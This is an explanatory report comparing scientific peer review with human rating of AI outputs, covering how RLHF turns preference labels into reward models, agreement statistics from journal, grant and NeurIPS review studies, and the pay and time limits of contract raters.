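# What peer review studies reveal about tired and hurried raters of AI outputs

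## How do journals, funders and AI developers use human judges?

In peer review, scientific journals, academic conferences and research funders ask researchers to judge other researchers' work before publishing or funding it. A reviewer reads a manuscript or grant application, scores it or recommends a decision, and usually writes comments. AI developers employ people for a similar task. These raters read a language model's answers and mark which are better, and the developers train the model on those marks.

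Social scientists have studied peer reviewers for decades. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, counts 52 published experiments inside working review systems, and the descriptive literature is far larger. Researchers have paid much less attention to raters of AI outputs, and very few studies have directly measured how haste or tiredness affects their judgements. Research on reviewers is the closest large body of evidence on how people judge difficult written work in quantity, though its relevance to raters depends on how similar the two jobs are.

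### Journals, conferences and grant panels

A journal takes manuscripts all year round. An editor turns some away at once and asks outside researchers who know the subject to review the rest, commonly two or three per manuscript. Many of those asked decline, so finding reviewers can take a while. Those who accept fit the work in between their other duties and return a report some weeks later, with advice to accept, revise or reject. The editor decides and may overrule them. If the authors revise the manuscript, the same reviewers often see it again.

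Large computer science conferences receive thousands of papers at a single deadline. The organisers recruit a correspondingly large pool of reviewers, many of whom have submitted papers themselves, and software helps match papers to reviewers. A journal reviewer usually has one manuscript at a time, but each conference reviewer gets several papers with the same due date, scores them on a numerical scale and writes comments. The authors then reply, the reviewers discuss, and a more senior researcher recommends a decision.

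Grant reviewers judge plans rather than finished work. The US National Institutes of Health spend around $50 billion a year on health research, about 80% of it through competitive grants, according to *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026). The study covers 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications by 6,014 reviewers for four Norwegian funders between 2013 and 2024. Two to nine reviewers scored each application from 1 (poor) to 7 (excellent), and since 2019 three of the four funders have used the same criteria of excellence, impact and implementation. Some reviewers were outside experts chosen for the particular topic, while others sat on a panel and scored whatever applications it received, including those outside their own field. Some reviewers handled more than a hundred applications. Panel members typically score applications on their own first, then meet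 to discuss and rank them.

Reviewers cannot look up the right answer in any of these settings. Boudreau points out that they normally judge from indirect signs, such as the choice of method and the fit with what the field already knows, rather than repeating an experiment or redoing an analysis. Their judgment is a forecast of how good the work will turn out to be. Even the correctness of a finished paper may take years of replication and criticism to settle.

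### From a preference label to a trained model

The standard way to train a model on raters' opinions is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The developer starts with a language model that already follows instructions reasonably well, gives it a prompt (a user's question or request), and has it write two answers. A rater reads both and says which is better. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, that the rater usually marks this on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". A five-point scale allows a tie, while Anthropic's early work used eight points, which forced raters to take a side. Before training, developers commonly reduce the mark to a winner and a loser, which discards most of that detail. The resulting record of one prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer is called a preference label. The preferred answer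 may not be good, because the rater picks the less bad one even when both are wrong.

A model in training writes far more answers than people could read, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes human ratings as costly, slow and inconsistent. So the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to rate answers in place of people. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.

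The difficulty is that raters gave comparisons and the developer wants scores. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two answers. Then the chance that a rater prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. The chance would be 50% if the scores were equal and 88% if A's score were 2 higher. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%.

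Training uses the formula to infer scores from labels, adjusting the scores until the labels that raters gave are as probable as possible. Each label widens or narrows the gap between two answers' scores, in proportion to the probability that the reward model had given to the opposite verdict. In the example, a rater who picks A widens the gap with a weight of 0.27, while a rater who picks B narrows it with a weight of 0.73. If 73 raters in 100 choose A, these changes cancel and the scores stay where they are. A label that contradicts the current scores therefore changes them more than one that confirms them, whether it comes from a slip or from sound judgement. Disagreement between raters, whatever its cause, leads the reward model to treat the two answers as differing only slightly in quality.

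Once the reward model is in place, the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Deep Learning for Physicists* shows that the simplest version of this is ordinary training on text, with each answer weighted by its score. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. They may then collect fresh labels on the improved model's answers and repeat the process; Meta collected data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. Some later projects skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the preference labels, a method called direct preference optimization. With either method, a rater's mistake on one pair of answers also affects how the model treats similar cases.

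Most public information about the people who rate AI outputs comes from the first projects. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the published documents for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The early projects he could trace had some 30 to 40 raters each, mostly under 35 and highly educated. Developers generally found them through outside vendors. The early datasets held 50,000 to 200,000 pairs of answers, and later ones held millions. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI assigned most comparisons to just one rater each to save money.

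OpenAI also chose those raters partly for agreeing with its own researchers. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), it usually screened out candidates whose judgements matched the researchers' less than 75% of the time. This helps with consistency, but it also means that the remaining raters agree partly because of how the company selected them. Anthropic did not formally screen raters for its early project, hoping that a more varied group would do better together.

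Lambert describes a typical contract for buying labels as about six weeks long, with the vendor delivering a batch every week. A small contract costs around $500,000. Buyer and vendor spend the first weeks adjusting the instructions, and the buyer expects to throw out more of the early data than of the later data. The weekly deadlines don't directly set how many minutes a rater has for each pair, but a late batch could shorten that time.

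### What human raters still do in 2026

Other methods have taken over much of the work of people who compare pairs of chatbot answers, and for the leading models human comparison may not be the main source of feedback. In AI feedback, a language model compares the answers, guided by principles that the developer has written down. In automatic checking, a program tests whether code runs or a sum is right. Chalkidis found that most alignment data in some recent projects came from models rather than people. Nobody outside the companies can say what the mix is for the latest models, and Lambert calls the exact balance between their human and AI preference data unknown.

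AI developers still use human judges where no program can check the answer. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* says developers use preferences when no right answer exists, as when choosing the better of two poems or the kinder of two tones. Much of the money now goes into rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an expert writes for a particular task and a person or model uses to grade answers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", reports that chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were not reliable enough to be useful, except in programming, where code can be checked by running it. Developers therefore set out to make tests for everything else, and have paid professionals billions of dollars to define what good financial analysis or advertising copy looks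 like.

The same feature describes two projects that a former content marketer, identified by the pseudonym Katya, worked on for Mercor, a company that sells training data. On the first, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask, then an ideal answer, then a rubric listing in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers checked the result. The project stopped without warning after two days. On the second, she graded real conversations between users and a chatbot on how well the chatbot had followed instructions and whether its tone was right. The offer for that project arrived on a Sunday evening, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes after she signed. Having just lost one project, she worked until she could no longer stay awake. Her account shows that people still grade chatbot answers as well as write rubrics, and that at least some of them do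 it while exhausted, though one worker's story cannot show how common this is.

Pay varies widely. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, which is roughly $130 per person. Katya first came across the business through an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour and up. Specialists earn $150 an hour or more, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), and recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor pays poets $150. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, its chief executive argues that AI companies need rubrics more than raw text. He has an interest in this claim because he sells rubrics, but the spending supports it.

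The companies publish very little about any of this. Chalkidis found detailed accounts in documents from 2022 and 2023 but almost nothing after that, and the most recent OpenAI and Anthropic documents in his survey don't make clear whether human preference data was used at all. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released their full human preference data and explained how they collected it. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items of disclosure. The average score was 31% on the twelve items about how a company acquires its data, which include the instructions it gives to data workers and what it pays them. Google scored 33%, Anthropic 25%, OpenAI 8% and xAI zero, while IBM scored 100%, so disclosure is at least possible. None of the 100 items deals directly with how long a rater has for each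 judgement or how long a session lasts, so even if a company scored perfectly, outsiders might not be able to tell whether its raters were tired.

### Agreement, error and noise

When nobody knows the right answer, researchers check whether judges agree instead. For numerical scores, they usually measure reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from the items rather than from who judged them. An ICC of 1 means the scores depend only on the item, and 0 means they carry no information about it. Hesselberg and colleagues give 0.75 as the common threshold for good reliability. At that level, a quarter of the variation comes from the reviewers and the circumstances.

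Averaging judges' scores raises reliability. If a single judge has reliability r, the average of k judges has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), by the Spearman–Brown formula. If r is 0.3, it takes seven judges to reach 0.75. The ICC also depends on how much the items differ. If every application in a round is about equally good, the ICC will be low even when the reviewers' scores are close together. For this reason, Hesselberg and colleagues mainly use a simpler measure, the distance between each reviewer's score and the average for that application.

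For choices between categories, such as accept or reject, A or B, the common measure is Cohen's kappa. It subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Raw agreement percentages from peer review and AI rating should not be compared without correcting for chance. If two AI raters agree on 75% of pairs and each chooses the left-hand answer half the time, they would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is 0.5. If two reviewers also agree on 75% of manuscripts but each rejects 80% of them, they would agree on 68% by chance, and kappa drops to 0.22.

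Judges can agree closely and still be wrong. Averaging many judgements reduces random error, the mistakes that differ from judge to judge, and four independent judges halve it. Averaging doesn't remove shared bias, which is when many judges make mistakes in the same direction. If every rater mistakes length for quality, a thousand raters will agree on the longer answer, and both kappa and the ICC may go up.

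There is some evidence that raters' inconsistency is not just random error. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets of human feedback and found that inconsistent answers leaned in a particular direction. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Purely random error would have left the averages roughly unchanged. However, the inconsistent raters may also have held different opinions from the rest, so error may not explain the whole shift.

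Raters can disagree without any of them being wrong. A detailed answer suits one user and bores another. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this ambiguity from labelling mistakes. Boudreau makes a similar point about reviewers, whose specialised training leads them to notice different things in the same paper.

Hesselberg and colleagues classify unwanted variation using a scheme from Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Level noise comes from judges being consistently harsh or lenient, as when one marks everything lower than a colleague would. Pattern noise comes from a judge's own reaction to a particular kind of item, as when a reviewer is hard on statistical proposals and easy on interview-based ones. Occasion noise is the variation within one person from one day or hour to the next. Telling occasion noise from pattern noise requires the same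 judge to see the same item twice, which review systems almost never arrange.

Level noise matters less when raters compare AI outputs, because a rater who thinks everything is poor still has to pick a winner. Comparisons remove most of it, but pattern noise and occasion noise remain. A large dataset would average out occasion noise from haste and fatigue, unless tired raters all fall back on the same shortcut. That would produce a shared bias, which more labels will not remove. The harm to a trained model depends heavily on whether haste and fatigue cause occasion noise or shared bias.

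### The two jobs compared

| | Reviewers | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Researchers, at the request of an editor, a conference or a funder | Contractors, mostly through vendors such as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI |
| Expertise | The same field or a neighbouring one; panel members also score work outside their speciality | From educated generalists to lawyers, doctors and poets |
| Pay | Usually nothing at journals and conferences; some funders pay a fee | Usually hourly; recent advertisements run from $45 for copywriting to the $400 for lawyers that PYMNTS reports |
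| Scores or comparisons | Scores or a recommendation for one item at a time, with written comments | Classically a choice between two answers; increasingly also grades against a rubric |
| Judges per item | Often two or three at journals; two to nine at the funders that Hesselberg and colleagues studied | Mostly one for InstructGPT; developers publish little about current practice |
| Does a right answer become known? | Sometimes, in part, years later | Rarely for matters of taste or tone; often for code and mathematics, where programs now do much of the checking |

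## How often do two reviewers, or two raters, agree?

Two reviewers who read the same work separately agree only a little more often than they would by chance. If one prefers manuscript A to manuscript B, the other does too about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Raters comparing AI outputs agree 56% to about 73% of the time, depending on the task. These rates depend heavily on how much the items differed in quality, so they are weaker evidence about either group's skill than they seem.

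### Journal manuscripts

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies of 19,443 manuscripts. The average reliability of a single reviewer's score was 0.34, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.28 to 0.40. About a third of the variation in scores therefore came from the manuscripts, and the rest came from the reviewers and the circumstances. For verdicts such as accept or reject, the average kappa was 0.17.

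A kappa of 0.17 is compatible with a reliability of 0.34, even though it looks much worse, because turning a score into a yes or no loses information. If two reviewers' scores have a reliability of 0.34 and follow a bell curve, and each reviewer accepts a quarter of the manuscripts, their kappa will be about 0.2.

The 0.34 average may be too high. Larger studies found lower reliability, and Bornmann and colleagues conclude that high figures are less trustworthy than low ones. When they gave large studies more weight, the average fell to 0.23. However, for nine of the 44 figures on scores, they squared a plain correlation between reviewers that was already comparable with an ICC, which lowered the average slightly. Neither the reviewers' field nor whether the journal hid the authors' names clearly explained why some studies found more agreement than others.

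Editors improve reliability by asking several reviewers. With a reliability of 0.34 for a single reviewer, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.61 for the average of three, and reaching the usual threshold of 0.75 takes six. The formula assumes that reviewers' errors are independent. If they all overrate the same fashionable method, the formula counts that shared bias as reliability.

### Grant applications

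Single reviews of grant applications are even less reliable. At the four Norwegian funders that Hesselberg and colleagues studied, reliability ranged from 0.18 at the Foundation Dam to 0.29 at the Norwegian Cancer Society. Averaging the three to five reviews that a typical application received raised it to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application, which hardly any funder could afford. Earlier studies they cite found 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund and 0.17 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation.

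The Foundation Dam had the lowest reliability even though its reviewers' scores were the closest together, on average 0.54 points from the application's mean on a seven-point scale. At the Kavli Trust the average distance was 1.00 points, but reliability was higher, at 0.26, because the applications differed more. Reviewers can therefore give similar scores without reliably telling applications apart. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework*, report good general agreement on 24,897 European proposals, with a median deviation of 5.4 points out of 100. Whether that is small enough to rank the proposals reliably depends on how much the proposals differed.

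Hesselberg and colleagues also looked for the sources of disagreement. They measured how far each review's score was from the average for its application, then analyzed what explained the variation in those distances, not in the scores themselves. Individual reviewers accounted for 3.1% of the variation and applications for 24.1%, while 55.2% remained unexplained. Most of the rest came from differences between funders, and nearly all of that from the Kavli Trust, which had only twelve reviewers. Correcting every reviewer's scores for harshness or leniency would have reduced disagreement by just 1.5%.

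Most disagreement therefore comes from how particular reviewers respond to particular applications. The unexplained 55.2% would include both the effects of a bad night's sleep and honest differences of opinion, and these data cannot separate the two. Outside experts in the topic disagreed roughly 15% more than other reviewers did, perhaps because they noticed debatable points that a generalist would miss, or because the funders sent them the most complex applications. Disagreement was slightly lower among in-depth reviews, which is relevant to the question of time in the next section.

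The lowest figure comes from a reconstruction of review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 experienced reviewers assess 25 real applications with the applicants' names removed. Each application got about three full reviews. The reliability of the overall scores was zero, with an upper confidence limit of 0.14. Boudreau points out that the NIH had eventually funded all 25 projects, but nine of them only after revision, and the team used the unsuccessful first versions of those nine. The reviewers were therefore trying to rank strong applications, and the result doesn't show that they would fail to tell strong from weak.

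Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes Pier and colleagues' explanation that each reviewer was internally consistent, but reviewers differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because Pier and colleagues also found almost no agreement about the weaknesses themselves, with an ICC of 0.02.

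The same research programme tested whether discussion helps. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), a set of slides for the NIH, gives the results as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does and can handle many judges. Alpha was 0.08 between individual reviewers. After the panels met, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels. Discussion brought members of the same panel closer to agreement with one another, but no closer to agreement with a different panel reading the same application.

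Agreement looks much higher in an older experiment, published by Cole, Cole and Simon in 1981 and described by Boudreau. They had 150 National Science Foundation proposals reviewed again, with about a dozen new reviews of each, compared with four or five in the original process. The old and new average scores correlated at 0.60 to 0.66, though the funding decision would still have changed for 25 to 30% of the proposals. Agreement was higher than in Pier and colleagues' study mostly because the experiment averaged so many reviews and included proposals that the foundation had turned down. From these correlations, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.2 for a single reviewer, much like the Norwegian results.

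### Duplicate committees at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, has twice sent a sample of papers to two separate committees without telling the reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence ran the 2014 experiment as programme chairs and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

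The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the test with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* On 203 papers, or 23%, the two committees reached different decisions, and about half of the acceptances would again have changed if the review had been rerun. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have conflicted on 35% of papers, so kappa is about 0.35. That is double the average Bornmann and colleagues found for single reviewers, as expected when each decision draws on at least three people.

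Many of the conflicts involved borderline papers. The senior researchers who recommended decisions had marked some papers as able to go either way, and if those count as agreements, the conflict rate drops to 16%. The organisers later showed these researchers the other committee's reviews and asked why the decisions differed. Respondents called the paper borderline in 48% of the answers, stood by the original decision in 45%, and thought the other committee had been right in 7%. But for 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite conclusions.

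For 2014, Cortes and Lawrence went further and split each score into three parts:

score = quality of the paper + harshness of the reviewer + personal opinion

They fitted this model to about 6,000 scores. The variances were 1.28 for the paper, 0.24 for harshness and 1.27 for opinion. Harshness made up about 9% of the variation, and the rest was split almost evenly between what reviewers shared and what was particular to one reviewer. The opinion term covers everything the other two leave over, so it includes misreadings and careless work as well as personal opinion.

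The even split probably overstates how much independent reviewers share. With harshness removed, it implies a reliability of 0.50 for one reviewer and, by the Spearman–Brown formula, 0.75 for the average of three. The two committees' average scores should then have correlated at about 0.75, but they correlated at 0.55 in 2014 and 0.58 in 2021. Cortes and Lawrence find the 0.55 consistent with the 0.50, but the 0.50 is the expected correlation between two single reviewers, not two averages. Their simulation also predicted that a second committee would accept a little over 60% of the papers the first accepted, whereas the 2014 experiment found 50%. They attribute this gap largely to the small sample, but the much larger 2021 experiment found 49%. The correlations between committees imply a reliability of about 0.3 for a single NeurIPS reviewer, close to the figure for journals. Reviewers on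 the same committee may have influenced one another, and any resulting agreement would appear as quality in the model.

Submissions to NeurIPS grew more than fivefold between the 2014 and 2021 experiments, and many researchers believed that reviewing had become more erratic. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that it had. This is poor evidence that a heavier load is harmless, because the number of reviewers also grew. In 2014, about 1,500 reviewers wrote some 6,000 reviews, or four per reviewer. In 2021, more than 8,000 reviewers covered about 9,000 papers with three or more reviews per paper, or roughly three or four per reviewer.

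### Putting scores and comparisons on one scale

Reviewers mostly give scores and raters have mostly chosen between two answers, so their agreement figures come in different units. One measure that works for both is how often two judges would put a random pair of items in the same order.

Suppose a judge's score for item A is q(A) + h + e(A). Here q is the quality that judges perceive in common, h is the judge's steady harshness, and e is everything else. The judge prefers A to B if the difference between the two scores is positive:

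difference = q(A) − q(B) + e(A) − e(B)

A judge's harshness doesn't affect which of two items they rank higher, as long as they are equally harsh on both. A reviewer who grows stricter during the day may rank two manuscripts in the wrong order if they read them hours apart. A rater who sees both answers together is largely protected from this drift.

The difference between a second judge's scores for A and B contains the same q(A) − q(B) but different errors. If quality has variance Q and error has variance E, each judge's difference has variance 2Q + 2E, and the two differences have covariance 2Q. Their correlation is therefore Q / (Q + E), which is the single-judge reliability r with harshness left out.

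The judges agree when both differences are positive or both are negative. If the scores are normally distributed, each pair of items corresponds to a random point on a plane, equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The first judge prefers A when the point falls on one side of a straight line through the centre, and the second judge has a line of the same sort. The angle between the two lines is arccos(r). The judges disagree only if the point falls in one of the two wedges between the lines, and those wedges take up arccos(r)/π of the circle. So:

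P(same order) = 1 − arccos(r)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A reliability of 0 corresponds to 50% agreement between two raters, and a reliability of 1 corresponds to 100%. The reliability of 0.34 for journal reviewers corresponds to 61% agreement. Agreement of 73% between raters implies a reliability of about 0.66.

The formula assumes normally distributed scores, no ties and randomly chosen pairs. It slightly underestimates agreement when the reviewers' reliability figures count harshness as error. In the NeurIPS 2014 model, removing harshness raises reliability from 0.46 to 0.50, but agreement only from 65% to 67%. The choice of pairs affects agreement far more. Raters will agree often when a developer pairs a strong model's answers with a weak model's, and the same raters will agree much less when a single model wrote both answers.

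### Raters of AI answers

Lambert names Nvidia's HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of human preference data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 pairs of answers from 17 language models, with three to five raters per pair and more than 6,400 raters in all. It reports a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, of 0.89. That would be almost perfect agreement, but the researchers calculated it after cleaning the data. They kept the three labels that agreed best for each pair, and discarded the pair if even those three were far apart or if any rater had called both answers invalid. The 0.89 therefore measures agreement in the finished dataset and is little guide to how often two raters agree.

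Cleaning of this kind raises measured agreement considerably. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had two of 33 graduate students label each of 720 pairs from an Anthropic dataset. Weighted kappa was 0.43 on all the pairs and 0.72 without the 13% that had the worst disagreements. For Nvidia's previous dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a similar rise in agreement on helpfulness, from 0.465 to 0.706, after at least two people had checked every rating.

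The students could choose A, B or no preference. Before any cleaning, they picked the same option 59% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. They made opposite choices on 19% of pairs, and on the remaining 22% only one student had a preference. Where both students picked a side, they agreed about 72% of the time. If each "no preference" counts as a coin toss, agreement across all pairs is about 66%. These two figures put a single student's reliability between 0.47 and 0.64 on the common scale. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI reported agreement of about 73%, or 0.66 on the same scale, but it had chosen its raters partly for agreeing with its own researchers.

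How often raters agree depends heavily on the task. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments and agreed on 56% of pairs, which implies a reliability of 0.19. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters compared 400 pairs of answers in conversations about dementia care and reached a kappa of 0.52. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) gave three raters four defined criteria for their comparisons. Kappa between them was 0.67 to 0.77, and all three gave the same label on 70 of 100 items. Researchers ran these small checks for their own projects, often to see whether a language model could replace the raters, and the labels may not resemble those that AI developers buy in bulk.

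| Judges and items | Published figure | Reliability of one judge | Same order for a random pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal reviewers (Bornmann and colleagues) | ICC 0.34 | 0.34 | 61% |
| Norwegian grant reviewers (Hesselberg and colleagues) | ICC 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.18 to 0.29 | 56–59% |
| NIH reviewers, strong applications only (Pier and colleagues) | ICC 0, upper limit 0.14 | 0 to 0.14 | 50–54% |
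| NeurIPS reviewers in 2021 (Beygelzimer and colleagues) | Correlation of 0.58 between committee averages | About 0.3 | About 60% |
| Raters of persuasive arguments (*STATe-of-Thoughts*) | 56% agreement | 0.19 | 56% |
| Raters of chatbot answers (Dsouza and Kovatchev) | 59% agreement with three options | 0.47 to 0.64 | 66–72% |
| Raters for InstructGPT, 2022 | About 73% agreement | 0.66 | 73% |

Raters of chatbot answers agree more on this scale than any group of reviewers. This may be because two short answers to the same question are easier to compare than two research papers on different subjects. Asking raters to compare answers instead of scoring them does not seem to explain the higher agreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev also had the students score each answer separately from 1 to 5, and inferred each student's preferences from the scores. Kappa was 0.38, almost the same as the 0.40 for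 direct comparisons, although developers often assume that comparisons give better data.

In the same experiment, the preference implied by a student's scores matched that student's direct choice 60% of the time, barely more often than two different students made the same choice. Correcting for chance widens the gap a little, to a kappa of 0.50 within students and 0.40 between students. The change of format accounts for some of the mismatch, but part of the apparent disagreement between raters is probably each rater's own inconsistency, which Ghafouri and colleagues also found in other preference datasets.

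### Agreement, accuracy and legitimate disagreement

None of these figures measures whether the judges were right. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers by their number of references, which would agree perfectly but choose badly. *TaP* (2025) reports that language models labelling 300 pairs of answers agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the agreement among human raters. The models may be better judges, or they may have learned the same habits from similar training data.

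A developer who tracks agreement between raters will notice haste only if hurried raters make different mistakes. If they all take the same shortcut, the developer will miss it, because they will still agree. Cortes and Lawrence argue that, since some reviewing errors are inevitable, it can be better for them to vary, because consistent errors would shut out the same kind of paper every time.

Some disagreement is also worth keeping, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that settling it by majority vote can under-represent some social groups. The NeurIPS committees of 2021 sometimes differed over how valuable a contribution was, and even great care might not have settled that. In other cases one committee missed an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had found, an error that more time might have prevented. A useful way to distinguish the two kinds of disagreement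 is to see whether two judges still disagree when both have as long as they want. The agreement studies can't do this because they did not vary how long the judges had.

### Rejecting weak work and ranking good work

Boudreau concludes from the experiments he reviewed that peer review filters out unacceptable work more reliably than it ranks good work. The figures people quote for this can mislead. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) reports that pairs of reviewers agreed 81 to 82% of the time on whether the poorer applications deserved funding, but only 33 to 35% of the time for the best ones. The second NeurIPS committee in 2021 would have confirmed about 85% of rejections but only 49% of acceptances.

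The NeurIPS committees confirmed a larger share of each other's rejections than of each other's acceptances, largely because most papers get rejected. Committees that accepted 23% of papers at random would confirm 77% of each other's rejections and 23% of each other's acceptances. The NeurIPS committees reversed about a third fewer decisions of each kind than random committees would.

Better evidence comes from looking only at strong work, where Pier and colleagues found near-zero reliability. At NeurIPS in 2021, the two committees selected 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for special presentations, but only three papers were on both lists, a conflict rate just 8% below chance. This result needs some caution because agreement on any noisy ranking drops near the very top, and the committees also considered how widely a talk would appeal.

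Reviewers' scores also predict later results poorly. Cortes and Lawrence counted citations seven years after the 2014 conference. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22, so low scores did carry some information. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, analysed 102,740 funded grants that had scored in the top 20% and found that the scores predicted each grant's productivity poorly. Citations are a crude measure of worth, and any score predicts less within a narrow range, but a funder that can fund only one application in ten has to choose within a range that narrow.

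This is probably because serious faults are easier to agree on than merits. Anyone who notices a broken proof will reject the paper, but choosing between two sound papers means weighing originality against rigour, and reviewers weigh them differently. Reviewers can also agree to reject weak work without agreeing on how bad it is. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, reviewers' scores varied more for the poorer applications than for the best ones, yet they agreed that the poorer ones should not get funding.

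As language models improve, raters may more often have to rank two competent answers, which is harder than rejecting a nonsensical one. Lambert reproduces an example in which ChatGPT offered a user two answers so similar in content that the developer could learn little from the user's choice. If raters, like reviewers, agree less when ranking good work than when rejecting bad work, they will agree least on pairs like that, and a rater short of time will have little except length or tone to decide by.

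## How much time do they get, and what does haste do?

A journal reviewer typically spends about five hours on a manuscript, while some raters of AI answers report limits of three to five minutes per task. Haste on that scale probably does some harm, but the evidence from reviewers is weak. Most of it compares reviewers who happened to take more or less time, and they may differ in other ways.

### Hours for reviewers, minutes for raters

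The five-hour figure is the median of reviewers' own estimates in *Global State of Peer Review* (2018), a survey by Publons, a company that kept records of researchers' reviewing. Reviewers usually fit those hours into several weeks, so one who replies after a month hasn't necessarily worked on the manuscript for longer than one who replies after ten days. Time pressure is what should matter for the judgement, meaning fewer working minutes than a careful judgement needs. A near deadline can cause time pressure but isn't the same thing.

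Time spent on grant reviewing is harder to measure. Hesselberg and colleagues had data on each reviewer's role but not on hours worked, and they say future datasets should include workload. Still, their counts allow a rough estimate. The Foundation Dam's 50 reviewers wrote 8,680 reviews between 2020 and 2024, or about 35 each per year. At five hours per application, each reviewer would spend more than four full working weeks a year on reviews, so many of them probably spend less than five hours on each application.

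Clients have a say in how much time raters get. FES, a German political foundation, describes average handling time as one of the most widely used measures in data work. The client agrees to this figure for how long a type of task should take, and it then determines the deadlines. Contractors in the United States often call a similar figure the average estimated time.

Most of what outsiders know about these figures comes from workers. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), a Bloomberg story, drew on six people working on Google's chatbot and on their written instructions. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* combines a survey of 160 data workers in the United States with 15 interviews, all from 2025. AWU-CWA is a union for workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, and TechEquity is an advocacy group.

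| Task | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a journal manuscript | About 5 hours | Median in the Publons survey |
| Auditing a chatbot's answer for Google | As little as 3 minutes | Documents that Alba describes |
| Checking facts for Google through a contractor | 5 minutes | One worker's account to AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Reading and grading an essay-length text, with feedback, for the platform Outlier | 5 minutes on average | A former worker's account to AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
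| Trying to provoke a model into misbehaving, for Outlier | Up to 2 hours | The same former worker |
| Writing a question, an ideal answer and a rubric for Mercor | Several hours | 凤凰网 |

Manuscripts are longer than chatbot answers, but that explains only part of the gap in time. A reviewer who spent five hours on a 6,000-word manuscript would cover 20 words a minute, while a rater who spent five minutes on two answers totaling 1,000 words would cover 200. That is close to an ordinary reading speed, so the rater would have almost no time to check a fact or reread a passage.

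Raters who exceed the time limit can lose pay. A worker at the contractor Telus told the union that they had five minutes to check a video that might last three hours, and were paid for five minutes even if the check took ten. On some Outlier projects, the task expires at the limit and the worker gets nothing. *digital boss* (Salomons, 2026) is a former government employee's account of his own contract work. The software gave his task to someone else when he exceeded the expected time, and it calculated his performance from how long he took. He considers himself quick with a computer, but he still had to rush.

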